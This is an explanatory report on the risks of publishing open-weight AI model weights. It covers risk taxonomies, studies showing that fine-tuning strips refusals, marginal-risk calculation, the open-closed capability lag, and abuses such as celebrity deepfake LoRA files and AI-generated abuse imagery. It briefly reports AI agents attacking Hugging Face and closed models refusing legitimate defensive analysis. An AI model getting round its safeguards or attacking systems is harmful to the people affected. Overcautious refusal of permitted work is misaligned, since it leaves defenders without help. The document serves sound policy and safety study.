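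Their most useful addition is "willful indifference", in which a company expects its product to harm society but sells it anyway to make money. Under the three categories, such a company looks much like one that made an honest mistake, since neither intended harm. Another of their types, "bigger than expected", is relevant to open release. In their fictional example, a developer tests a chatbot for stressed users, without including groups of friends in the test, and then publishes a version that people can download. More than half of people in their twenties start using it. When groups of friends all receive the same advice to get away from what is stressing them, many leave their jobs or colleges together.

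But it is often hard to find out what a company expected. In another of their stories, auditors find no conclusive evidence against a harmful company because its systems are too opaque to analyse. The scheme also fits malicious use poorly when the criminal did not build the model, because most of the questions are about what the creators expected and intended.

*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), catalogues risks from earlier publications, including Critch and Russell's paper. Its compilers code risks by entity (whether a human or an AI caused the risk), intent (whether the outcome was intentional) and timing (whether the risk arose before or after deployment). They use "other" where neither answer fits. They have coded 1,480 of 1,725 risks this way.

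Separate codes can describe combinations that the three categories miss. For example, a doctor who copies a chatbot's wrong diagnosis causes harm unintentionally after deployment, and calling this a malfunction would leave out her part in it. Coding the timing is also useful, because an agent can do damage during testing, before its developer has released it. But three codes with three possible values each give 27 combinations, which makes them more complex to use than three categories. The codes also work best when a harm has one main cause, so they are less informative about a loss of trust that thousands of people produced together.

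The table below applies the four schemes to the hard cases. The classifications follow from the schemes' definitions and are not the authors' own.

| Case | Shah and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues | Critch and Russell | *The AI risk repository* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot helps a criminal | Misuse | Malicious use | Depends on what the developer expected | Human, intentional |
| An agent attacks without instructions | Misalignment or mistake | Rogue AI or organisational risk | Depends on what the developer expected | AI, intentional or unintentional |
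| Fakes reduce trust in recordings | Structural risk | Malicious use for each fake; unclear for the total | Diffusion of responsibility | Human, unintentional for the loss of trust |
| People rely on AI until they lose control | Structural risk | AI race, if competition drives it | Diffusion of responsibility | Human, unintentional |

None of the schemes has a category for open release, which is a risk factor rather than a harm. But open release limits the remedies that Shah and colleagues propose for misuse. Monitoring users, restricting access and protecting the weights from theft all depend on the developer keeping the weights private. Removing a dangerous capability before release would not depend on this, but in 2025 they described a reliable method for doing so as technically elusive. They also suggest using AI to strengthen society's defences, which does not depend on who holds the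 weights.

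## What changes when anyone can download the weights

Suppose a company publishes a new model on Hugging Face, and a man who runs investment scams downloads it. If he had used the company's own chatbot, the company could have filtered his requests, noticed what he was doing and closed his account, but it can't do any of this when he runs a private copy. The company also can't monitor or control a hospital that downloads the model to summarise patients' notes, but for the hospital this is an advantage.

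### Nobody can recall the copies

On Wednesday the company discovers that the model is much better at fraud than its tests suggested. It deletes the file, and Hugging Face removes the copies that others posted there, but the scammer's copy still works. Bengio and colleagues consider such removals a significant barrier to many casual users with bad intentions, but a determined person can get the model from another site or from someone who saved it.

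Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back afterwards. Their framework is a joint work of Concordia AI, a social enterprise concerned with AI safety, and Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes the weights of its GLM models. A developer who underestimates the risks of a hosted model can restrict it within hours, but if the weights are already public, the developer has to rely on other people's defences.

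### Hosted safeguards disappear, and built-in ones can be trained away

The scammer's copy lacks the company's hosted safeguards and has only the built-in ones, mainly a tendency to refuse. Some developers do very little to train this in. The non-profit SaferAI found that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks it set in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The closed Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test. Open release does not explain all of this gap, because a developer can train an open-weight model to refuse often. It is harder to keep the model refusing once other people can train it further.

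Researchers have proposed many defences to make refusals last. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) examines two. The designers of one had reported that their protected version of Llama-2-7B-Chat still refused over 90% of harmful test questions after an attack. The designers of the other had tested theirs against 28 attacks. Qi and colleagues repeated these tests almost unchanged and found that random variation between runs could be enough to make either defence fail.

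They compare the problem to rating household safes. A TL-15 rating means that a safe can withstand an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes, and it is useful because it is limited. They want developers to limit their claims about safeguards in the same way, and accept that imperfect defences may still make attacks harder.

An attacker with a private copy has much longer than 15 minutes. *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested whether six defences, most of them from 2025 or later, withstood prolonged attacks on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. It scored answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that complied with a harmful request specifically and convincingly. In all 72 runs, the model scored higher at the end than at release, by 0.37 on average. In the most aggressive runs on Llama-3.1-8B, the protected models finished within 0.013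 of the unprotected one. However, one defence kept one model's score low throughout, and in several runs the model became more harmful only as it lost general ability.

That last result matters because a model that will answer any question about explosives is of little use to a bomber if its answers are wrong. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) therefore counted an attack only if the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. They attacked 21 open-weight models of up to about 8 billion weights, five of them with added defences. Every one had a worst-case harmfulness score above 0.74 on the same scale. One defence lowered the worst case by 0.12. But even before any attack, the protected model scored only about 0.18 on the knowledge test, compared with 0.45 for the ordinary version, so few people would choose to use it.

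In early tests on larger models, Hossain and colleagues reached scores of 0.88 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B, so moderate size does not protect a model. The leading open-weight models of 2026 are many times larger, and the results may not carry over exactly. The evidence is also mostly about refusals. Removing dangerous material before training appears to be a longer-lasting safeguard, according to Tse and colleagues.

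Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The tests largely support his view when the attacker is determined. But Bengio and colleagues note that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove a safeguard, so a refusal that an expert could undo may still stop an impulsive teenager.

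Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can test what the model could do without its safeguards. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the difference in dangerous abilities between models with and without safeguards grows with model size, which makes such tests more important for larger releases. In July 2025, *The Safety Gap Toolkit* found no public sign that the leading open-weight developers were testing for this thoroughly. OpenAI did so the following month for its gpt-oss models. It reported that versions it had fine-tuned for harm did not reach its "high" capability thresholds, though OpenAI was assessing its own product.

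### The developer cannot see use or trace abuse

In 2026 Anthropic disclosed that people had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. It could detect this because Claude runs on servers it oversees. CBS News reports that Anthropic banned and reported the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Some of the abuse had already happened by then, so keeping a model closed does not prevent all misuse. But the company that published its weights on Monday cannot take any of these steps against the scammer, because his requests never leave his computer.

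Tse and colleagues suggest that developers watch for indirect signs, such as the kinds of abuse seen on similar hosted models and the altered versions people post publicly. The company might learn from these signs that fraud is common, but it would not find this man through them.

The lack of visibility also distorts the evidence, because closed providers can count the accounts they ban but nobody can count the private copies of open-weight models used for abuse. Provider statistics will therefore tend to make closed models look worse by comparison, and a shortage of recorded cases involving open-weight models is weak evidence that few exist. Data from police reports and seized computers is less affected.

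### Corrections reach only those who install them

A month after publication, the company learns that the model sometimes invents drug doses when it summarises long notes, and it releases a corrected version. It could replace the faulty model overnight for every customer who uses it on the company's own servers. But the hospital's copy stays faulty until someone there installs the new version, and the same is true of any product that a software firm has built on the old one. Bengio and colleagues point out that the original developer cannot guarantee that any of these users will install it.

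When someone finds a wording that gets past a closed model's refusals, the provider can block it. The same kind of wording will work on a scammer's downloaded copy for as long as he keeps the file, because he will never install a version that refuses more of his requests.

This has some benefit for careful users. The hospital can keep a version that its staff have tested for months, whereas a closed provider may change or withdraw a model that its customers depend on.

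### Anyone can specialise the model or pass on an altered version

The hospital fine-tunes its copy on its own notes to teach the model the staff's abbreviations, while the scammer fine-tunes his to sound like the staff of a particular bank. These are technically much the same process, and the company could not have allowed one and prevented the other once both had the weights.

If the scammer then posts his version online, other people can use it without having to alter anything. Tse and colleagues emphasise that once a skilled team has removed a model's safeguards, ordinary users can download the result, so it is less reassuring that most users couldn't remove the safeguards themselves. Hosting platforms can delete altered versions they recognise, but according to *Beyond the Binary*, Hugging Face already had more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, too many for anyone to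 examine closely.

Licences also do little to prevent misuse. *Beyond the Binary* mentions allegations that Chinese users used Meta's models for military purposes that the licence forbade. When people modify a model and repost it, the new version may not carry the original restrictions.

### What the same access allows honest users to do

The researchers could run every durability test described above because they had the weights. Hossain and colleagues could attack 21 models without asking the developers for permission, and publish results that some developers may not have liked.

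Some safety research requires a model's weights. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to work out how a model produces an answer by examining the numbers inside it as it runs. People who can only send the model questions and read its answers cannot see those numbers. Published weights also let other scientists repeat an experiment on exactly the same model years later. Someone is more likely to find a fault when more people inspect a model, though Bengio and colleagues caution that this is not guaranteed. The number of researchers who examine a model may range from hundreds to none, depending on how popular it is.

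The hospital wanted its own copy so that it could process patients' notes on its own machines, without sending them to another company, perhaps in another country. The same privacy also hides what the scammer does with the model, and a developer who releases the weights cannot offer it to the hospital alone.

Publishing a model's weights also affects cost. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) explains that once DeepSeek had published R1, any company could offer it to customers, so the cost of renting suitable chips limited the price. But open-weight models are not always cheap. Kimi K3, a 2026 model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, cost $3 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $15 per million of output, and Moonshot did not present it as a discount product. The larger savings go to downstream developers, such as those working in languages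 that large companies neglect, because they don't have to pay for pre-training.

Defenders also benefit from open-weight models, including ones with weak safeguards. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff needed to take apart the attackers' code. CBS News reports that closed models, including Claude Opus, blocked this work because their safeguards mistook it for an attack, so Hugging Face used open-weight models to help. *Chinese GLM-5.2 steals the spotlight after Hugging Face breach* (Udinmwen, 2026) says one of these was GLM-5.2, which had refused none of SaferAI's hacking tasks.

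More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, made a similar argument in a letter that month. They urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights and said that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use, but acknowledged "real and distinct risks". Many of the signatories have a commercial interest in the outcome. The Hugging Face case supports their point about defence, but it is a single incident and does not show that defenders gain more than attackers.

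### Closed models can leak too

Skilled attackers often get past the safeguards of closed models too, so comparing an open-weight model with a perfectly guarded closed one would exaggerate the effect of publication. According to Tse and colleagues, customers can sometimes override a hosted model's refusals by fine-tuning it through its provider. Bengio and colleagues warn that attackers may study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones, so one developer's release can make another's product easier to attack.

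A closed provider can still respond to misuse, for example by blocking a trick that worked yesterday or noticing that one customer has sent 4,000 requests about the same bank. It loses that chance if someone steals the weights or an employee leaks them. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025. They found other break-ins at leading AI companies, including one into Microsoft's email systems, and research suggesting that AI data centres might not withstand the most capable attackers. Some security improvements would take years.

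Theft of a model's weights could be worse than publication, because the most capable models are usually closed and their developers have not prepared them for release. But theft might do less damage if the thief were a government, which would have good reason to keep the model secret and so out of the hands of scammers. If the weights leaked onto the public internet, all the changes described above would happen at once, and the developer would have no chance to first test a version with its safeguards removed.

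### The limit set by hardware

Anyone can download the weights, but running the model takes what Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* calls "sufficient hardware". Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If each takes up one byte, they fill 2,800 gigabytes, or the memory of 35 specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. A model with 20 billion weights, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, would need 20 gigabytes at the same precision and fit on one chip. Running a very large model at a useful speed is expensive, even though storing it is cheap, and fine-tuning it generally takes still more memory.

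Tse and colleagues conclude that the risk from the largest open-weight models comes mainly from well-resourced actors, who have the necessary computing power and expertise. These requirements would plausibly stop a lone scammer with a laptop, but they are less likely to stop a criminal group that can rent chips by the hour. The group also needs to alter the model only once, and could then sell access to people without suitable hardware.

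Many open-weight models are small enough to avoid the problem. The ten most downloaded text-generation models in July 2025 differed about 400-fold in size, according to *Beyond the Binary*. Cheaper models can also do well. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) compared 26 models on a cybersecurity benchmark. GLM-5.3-flash came first when the models had up to 300 messages to complete a task, and its run cost $2. Kimi K3 finished just behind, at 19 times the cost. Kimi K3 came first when the limit was 70 messages, but the cheaper model might still be good enough for a criminal with a modest budget.

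The hardware limit will probably loosen further, so it delays wide access to a given ability more than it prevents it. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, cites an estimate that the efficiency of language models doubles about every 8.4 months. At that rate, a level of performance that takes 1,000 chips to train today would take about 370 a year later. The estimate is uncertain, ranging from 5 to 13 months, and Kembery warned that progress could level off. It also covers only training, though smaller models usually need less computing power to run too.

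### What these mechanisms predict for each category

Releasing weights should increase malicious use more than the other two risks, because refusals, monitoring and account bans exist largely to stop people who intend harm. The increase should be greatest where a small model is good enough and closed providers refuse to help, as with sexual images of real people. It should be slight for tasks that any chatbot will do, such as writing a polite letter about a false invoice. For cyberattacks and biological weapons, the increase depends largely on whether the best open-weight models are capable enough and whether the attacker can afford to run them. If this reasoning is right, investigators should find criminals using altered open-weight models mainly for tasks that closed models refuse.

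When weights are public, more people can look for the faults that cause malfunctions and repair them, but old faults should survive in copies and products whose owners do not update. The developer also loses the power to shut down every copy, which could increase the risk of loss of control, though safety researchers gain more to study. Losing that power would matter only if a model could evade control in the first place and find enough hardware to keep running.

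Among systemic risks, as Bengio and colleagues use the term, dependence on a few providers should fall when weights are published, because customers can move to another host or run a model themselves. Publishing weights could also lead thousands of products to share one model's faults. Any effect on jobs should come mainly through lower prices and faster adoption, and would be hard to separate from the effect of AI in general.

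Tse and colleagues leave loss of control and systemic risks out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that open release makes either worse. They say they will add both if such evidence emerges. Z.ai, which publishes open-weight models, has an interest in their conclusion. Private copies are also hard to observe, so a lack of evidence is less informative than it would be for a hosted service.

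## Marginal risk: how the effect of a release is measured

A criminal who writes a fraudulent email with an open-weight model might have sent much the same email without it. He could have written it himself, copied an old one or got a closed model to write it. To measure the harm a release causes, researchers have to compare the world with the release to the world without it. They call the difference marginal risk. Bengio reported in January 2025 that experts broadly agreed to judge open release this way, but that most research did not measure the marginal risk of open models.

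### The formula

Marginal risk is a subtraction:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

Expected harm is the probability of each harm times its severity, added up over the harms in question. The baseline covers everything people could still use if the developer kept the weights private, including search engines, textbooks, ordinary software, closed models and open-weight models that others have already published.

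A very dangerous model can therefore have a low marginal risk if people can already download something just as dangerous. Marginal risk can even be negative if a release helps defenders more than attackers. It also changes as other developers catch up, so the same weights might add a lot of risk in January and almost none in December.

### Six steps for estimating it

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) turned the idea into a six-step procedure based on how computer security specialists analyse threats. The steps are shown here for spear-phishing, which is fraud using emails tailored to each victim.

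1. Identify the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. For example, a criminal with few skills might have a model write thousands of personal emails.
2. Estimate the existing risk, meaning how common and costly such fraud already is without open models.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters and laws against fraud.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The emails might get past filters that stop human writers, or they might be no better than what criminals already send.
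5. Judge how easily defenders could respond, for example by using AI to improve the filters.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. One assumption here might be that writing the emails is what holds criminals back, when the hard part could be moving the stolen money.

In the fourth step, the analyst must choose a baseline. If the baseline is a hosted model, Kapoor and colleagues expect the analyst to check how well its safeguards work.

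Kapoor and colleagues then applied the steps to seven existing studies, one for each of seven threats that people had linked to open models. They found six of the seven studies incomplete.

| Threat | What the study offered | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Spear-phishing | A clear account of how low-skilled criminals could leave the writing to a model | How well email services already stop such messages |
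| Malware | A broad description of the threat | Any incident involving an open model; a comparison with the internet or closed models |
| Disinformation | Evidence that models make content cheaper | Whether the content works; the cost of spreading it |
| Pandemic pathogens | A clear account of the threat from untrained people | A comparison with information already on the internet |
| Voice-cloning scams | Some discussion of how openness adds risk | Much direct comparison with closed models or other technology |
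| Fake nude images of real people | Evidence that open models drove the growth of services that make them | A comparison with closed models or Photoshop |
| Child sexual abuse material | Evidence on all six steps | Nothing |

The study of child sexual abuse material was complete partly because it measured the baseline. It found that less than 1% of the material on the forums examined was photorealistic and computer-generated, and that most of the computer-generated material came from the Stable Diffusion image models, whose weights are public. Researchers could then compare a later rise with that baseline and say which models were responsible.

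Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that an incomplete analysis can still reach the right conclusion. They found that six studies had not demonstrated a marginal risk, which does not show that the risk was small. They chose only one study per threat and did not require it to have compared open models with anything. Some of the 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta and Hugging Face.

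The procedure does not automatically favour open release, however. When Kapoor and colleagues applied it to two threats, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the new ones too. They judged it considerable for fake nude images, because open models could learn to depict a particular person and run on an ordinary laptop, and plausible defences seemed hard to find. These judgements date from February 2024, when models were much weaker.

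Kapoor and colleagues admit that their procedure isn't enough to decide whether to publish a model. It has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, or to count what society loses when a developer keeps a useful model private. It also can't cover threats that nobody has thought of. And it deals only with intentional harm, so measuring the marginal risk of a malfunction or a systemic harm requires adapting it.

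### A worked example

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose that 1,000 people a year would like to use AI for a certain kind of fraud, and that the only model good enough is closed. Of these people, 5% get past the safeguards, and 2% of those who do so then succeed:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 successful fraud a year

Now a developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. The safeguards no longer stop anyone, but some people lack the hardware or the skill to run it, so 60% can use it. The same 2% of users succeed:

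1,000 × 0.60 × 0.02 = 12 successful frauds a year

The release adds 11 frauds a year. If each costs the victim $10,000, the marginal risk is $110,000 a year. (The 400 people who cannot run the open model could still try the closed one, which would add 0.4 of a fraud, but the example ignores them.)

The open model is no better at fraud than the closed one, so the whole increase comes from more people being able to use it. The size of the increase therefore depends on how good the closed model's safeguards are. If 30% of people could get past them instead of 5%, the closed model alone would lead to 6 frauds a year, and the release would add only 6 more.

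Changing the baseline can matter even more. If an equally capable open-weight model already exists, there are 12 frauds a year with or without the release, so the release adds none. If no such model exists yet but another developer will publish one in four months, the release adds frauds at a rate of 11 a year for four months, or about 4 in total.

One model can thus have a marginal risk of 11 frauds a year, 4 frauds in total or none, and people who agree on every fact about the model may still disagree about whether publishing it is dangerous. Kapoor and colleagues think such hidden differences explain much of the disagreement over open models, because earlier studies made different assumptions and covered different steps.

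Measuring each release against the baseline can also miss harm that several releases cause together. Suppose two companies plan to publish equally capable models in the same week. Each can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing, because the other's model will be available anyway, but together the two releases add 11 frauds a year. A regulator who assesses releases one at a time would approve both.

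OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's leading closed model on questions about practical laboratory knowledge relevant to biological risk. Two open-weight models that were already available, DeepSeek's R1-0528 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, scored about the same. The release made nearly the same knowledge as the closed model's available without any provider's filters, but it changed little compared with what the two open models already offered. OpenAI still concluded that the release could add some new capability.

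### When small increases add up

If each release adds only a little risk, a developer can defend every one while the total keeps growing. Suppose the risk starts at 100 on some scale and each release raises it by 10%. The risk is 110 after one release, 121 after two and, because the increases compound, about 259 after ten.

Bengio calls this the "boiling frog" scenario, after the story of a frog that stays in slowly heating water until it dies. Bengio and colleagues repeated the warning in 2026. Each new model is compared with a world that already contains the previous ones, so a level of risk that was once alarming becomes normal. The steady 10% is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real increments. If each release instead added 10 points, a tenth of the original risk, the total after ten releases would be 200, still double the original.

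Bengio proposed in January 2025 that companies or regulators should first decide how much risk they will tolerate, keep that limit stable, and check each increase against it. With a limit of 150, the first four releases in the example could go ahead, since they bring the total to 146. The fifth would bring it to 161, so the developer would have to hold it back or make it safer, even though its percentage increase is no larger than the others.

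A fixed limit is hard to apply because somebody has to estimate the total risk, which is more difficult than estimating whether one model is worse than another. Tse and colleagues note that nobody has yet set out risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models. They propose "red lines" for unacceptable outcomes and "yellow lines" that give early warning, and they argue for a wider safety margin before an open release. Developers would also need to adopt the same limit. If one company stops at 150 and its competitors carry on, the total risk keeps rising and the company that stopped loses customers.

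Better defences can offset these increases. If banks and email providers cut the risk by about 9% between one release and the next, they cancel an increase of 10%. If they cut it by only 5%, the total risk still grows, but it reaches about 155 after ten releases instead of 259. Bengio wrote, without giving figures, that stronger defences could keep marginal risk low even as models improve.

Defences matter especially for open-weight models because developers cannot bring the total down by withdrawing old ones. But defences may not keep pace. In 2026, Bengio and colleagues found little concrete evidence on how effective most measures are at making society more resilient to AI-related harms. Some defensive tools also help attackers. A program that finds software flaws, for example, is useful for exploiting them as well as repairing them.

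### How far open-weight models are behind

The marginal risk of publishing a leading closed model's weights depends heavily on how soon someone else would publish the weights of an equally good model. This is usually estimated from the open-closed lag, the time the best open-weight models take to match an earlier result of the best closed models. The lag hardly matters for a new model that only matches existing open-weight models, because the baseline already includes models as good as the new one.

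Published estimates of the lag range from about three months to about a year. Bengio and colleagues put it at less than one year in the text of the 2026 edition and at approximately one year in a chart caption. The chart uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from 39 benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single measure of ability. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index, used it in October 2025 and found an average lag of three months. The difference therefore probably comes more from how people convert scores into months than from the scores.

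In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had been an average of four months behind since January, or 8 points on the index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its work on the subject, has only narrower estimates from then to the end of October 2026. In September, open-weight models were about seven months behind on a test of understanding photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, and in October they were six to seven months behind on cyber tasks.

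Researchers measure a lag by picking a score and counting the months between the first closed model to reach it and the first open-weight model to do so. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method with a different index, from the company Artificial Analysis. In June 2026 the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 51, which GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model in June, Claude Fable 5, scored 60. The 3.4-month lag measures how long open-weight models took to match a score of 51, and does not predict how long they will need to reach 60.

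*How far behind are open models*, an analysis from spring 2026, distinguishes the backward-looking gap, which is how long open models took to match a past closed model, from the forward-looking gap, which is how long they will take to match a current one. When OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, nobody could know how long an open-weight model would take to match it. DeepSeek's R1 passed several of the same scores in January 2025, which put the gap at 4.3 months. A developer considering publishing a closed model today needs to know the forward-looking gap, but can only estimate it from the backward-looking gap by assuming that the future will resemble the past.

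The lag between closed and open-weight models has varied. According to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, open-weight developers needed more than a year to match GPT-4 on WeirdML, a set of machine-learning tasks, which they did with Llama 3 405B. On the same tasks, R1 came four months after o1-preview but did not fully catch up. Researchers also disagree about whether the gap has narrowed or widened since then. Bengio and colleagues wrote that major open-weight releases had narrowed it during 2025, whereas *How far behind are open models* found that it was smallest around the release of R1 and had been growing ever since.

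### Why benchmarks may mislead

*How far behind are open models* compared results on 17 benchmarks, which gave about 110 separate measurements. Open-weight models were roughly four to six months behind on the nine benchmarks with public questions and roughly eight to ten months behind on the eight with private questions.

One explanation is that some developers of open-weight models train on public test questions, accidentally or deliberately, which can raise their scores without making the models more capable. If so, the private benchmarks give a more realistic picture. The analysis speculates that the gap is even larger on real work, because big closed developers have more varied data and more feedback from business customers.

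Other faults push the private estimate up. People who run private benchmarks often test Chinese open-weight models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a badly configured host can make a model perform worse than it should. Several of the private benchmarks are also not fully private. OpenAI had some access to one of them, FrontierMath, which may have helped closed models reach high scores early. The analysis also depended on judgements about which measurements to accept. Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model, made most of these judgements, and people then reviewed them and sometimes overruled them.

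Even good capability scores have wide margins of error. On Epoch AI's index, the open-weight Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026, with a plausible range from 148 to 159. GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025, with a range from 146 to 158. These ranges overlap so much that GPT-5 could easily be the more capable model. A small error in a score can shift the estimated date when an open-weight model matched a closed one by months.

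A gap in points does not correspond to a fixed lag in months either. Epoch AI compares the average gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart, yet it gives the lag as four months. This may be partly because scores jump when one company overtakes another, so a model can be far behind the leader in points and still match a fairly recent model.

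A general index can also be a poor measure of the ability that matters for a particular harm. On Epoch AI's index, gpt-oss-120b was 9 points behind GPT-5, which came out two days later, but on OpenAI's biology questions it almost equalled the company's leading closed model. Anyone estimating its marginal risk in biology from the index would have expected a much bigger gap.

In the invented fraud example, if the lag is four months, publishing the closed model's weights adds about 4 frauds before an equally capable open model would have appeared. If the lag is ten months, the upper estimate from the private benchmarks, it adds about 9. The choice of benchmark alone more than doubles the estimated marginal risk, so a developer who quotes a lag without saying how researchers measured it leaves out a large part of the calculation.

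### Time to prepare

The lag may also give society time to prepare. If a new ability appears first in a closed model, the provider can watch for abuse and ban accounts while others strengthen their defences. By the time criminals can download an equally capable model, their targets may be harder to attack. For example, a bank that sees a closed model convincingly imitate a customer's voice could stop accepting voices as proof of identity before open-weight models gain that ability.

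This argument is reasonable and fits Bengio and colleagues' broader case for preparing before a harm occurs. They mention that governments could encourage leading AI companies to give defenders early and discounted access to their models. Defenders would then know roughly what was coming and could test their protections against it. They might otherwise make little progress in those months.

How useful the time is depends on the defence. Within four months, a bank can change its rules and an email provider can retrain a filter. A legislature is unlikely to pass a law that quickly, and a hospital with a small budget may take years to replace old computers. If the true lag is nearer to ten months than four, defenders could finish more of this work in time, but not the slowest parts.

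The cost of hardware gives defenders who deal mainly with amateurs some extra time. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the performance of the leading models within a year, so a lone scammer with a gaming computer might get a new ability some months after a well-funded criminal group.

The head start exists only while the most capable models stay closed. If the developer of the world's best model published its weights on the day of release, attackers and defenders would get the new ability at the same time, and defenders would have no time to prepare. The early frauds in the worked example would then be only part of the harm, because fraud would also affect people whose banks had received no warning.

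## Malicious use: fake images, fraud and influence

Fake sexual images, cloned voices and political propaganda all require models that produce realistic pictures, sound or text. Hosted services refuse requests for sexual images far more often than requests for the other two, so publishing a model's weights adds a great deal to the risk of fake sexual images and, on the evidence so far, much less to the risk of fraud and propaganda.

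### How a sexual fake harms someone

A boy who wants to humiliate a classmate can use an AI tool to turn a few photographs from her social media account into a nude picture, then post it in a group chat. The picture hurts her even if everyone in the chat knows it is fake. A blackmailer could threaten to send the same picture to her family unless she pays. Bengio and colleagues cite a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries in which 2.2% said someone had generated intimate images of them without their consent.

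People used Photoshop to make fake nude images of others long before 2022, but it took skill and time. Anyone can now run an open-weight image model without the filters that hosted services use to block nudity, and can fine-tune it to reproduce a particular face.

The usual method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of extra numbers to add to them. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, for example, holds almost 16.8 million numbers. LoRA expresses the change to this grid as the product of two thin grids, such as 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, which together hold about 131,000 numbers, less than 1% of the original. Training so few numbers costs little money, and the resulting file is easy to post online, but it works only with the weights of the base model.

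### Downloadable models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, found 34,439 model variants that uploaders had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a website for sharing image models. Users had downloaded them about 14.9 million times since November 2022. Four in five were LoRA files, and many uploaders said they had needed as few as 20 photographs to make one. Some of the people depicted were not widely known, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

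The researchers hand-labelled 15,349 variants of two open-weight model families, Stable Diffusion and Flux. Of these, 2,083 depicted identifiable people, and 96% of those people were women.

The timing suggests that open releases helped cause the growth. Uploads jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. That month, 44% of new Flux LoRA files on Civitai depicted identifiable people. Cheaper fine-tuning and the growth of Civitai could also have contributed, and the study cannot separate these causes.

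It also counts models, not pictures. One download might lead to no fakes or to thousands, and the count omits variants that people trade privately. For ethical reasons, Hawkins and his co-authors generated no images, so they had to judge each variant's purpose from its name, tags and description. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the celebrity variants "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Civitai forbids sexual depictions of real people, so uploaders have a reason to avoid explicit tags.

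The study shows how a few people can supply variants to many others. Only 2,804 accounts had uploaded the celebrity variants, an average of about 5,300 downloads per uploader. One account had uploaded 975 of them. Most users therefore didn't need to know how to fine-tune a model.

Hawkins and colleagues did not estimate how many fakes people would have made with closed models instead, so their numbers do not measure the marginal risk of releasing Flux or Stable Diffusion. Still, it is hard to dispute that open weights contributed to the sexual fakes made with LoRA files. A LoRA file is useless without a base model, and people could make and run these files freely because the developers had published the weights.

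### Child sexual abuse material

*Generative ML and CSAM* (Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff, 2023), from the Stanford Internet Observatory and the child-protection organisation Thorn, warned early about AI-generated child sexual abuse material. It described how the open-source community had made AI pornography of adults increasingly realistic, and how offenders were using the same models and techniques to depict children. It was the only one of seven studies that Kapoor and colleagues found complete.

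Offenders fine-tune models on existing child sexual abuse images to make new images of the same victims, according to a case study in Partnership on AI's *Synthetic Media Framework* (2024). They also sexualise innocent photographs of children, sometimes to extort the children. The case study traces this abuse to Stable Diffusion 1.5, which its developers had released with good intentions.

The training data was part of the problem. In *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Hendrix (2023) interviewed Thiel, who had found more than 1,000 verified abuse images in a dataset that developers had used to train models such as Stable Diffusion 1.5. Thiel could find them because the dataset was open, whereas outsiders cannot check a company's private training data in the same way.

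The Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation that finds abuse images online and works to remove them, publishes the most regular figures. The table below uses the totals in its *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)*. The numbers of still images for 2024 and 2025 were calculated by subtraction. The 2026 figure comes from the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

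| Period | AI-generated still images | AI-generated videos |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | about 4,600 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | 6,310 | Not in the latest figures |

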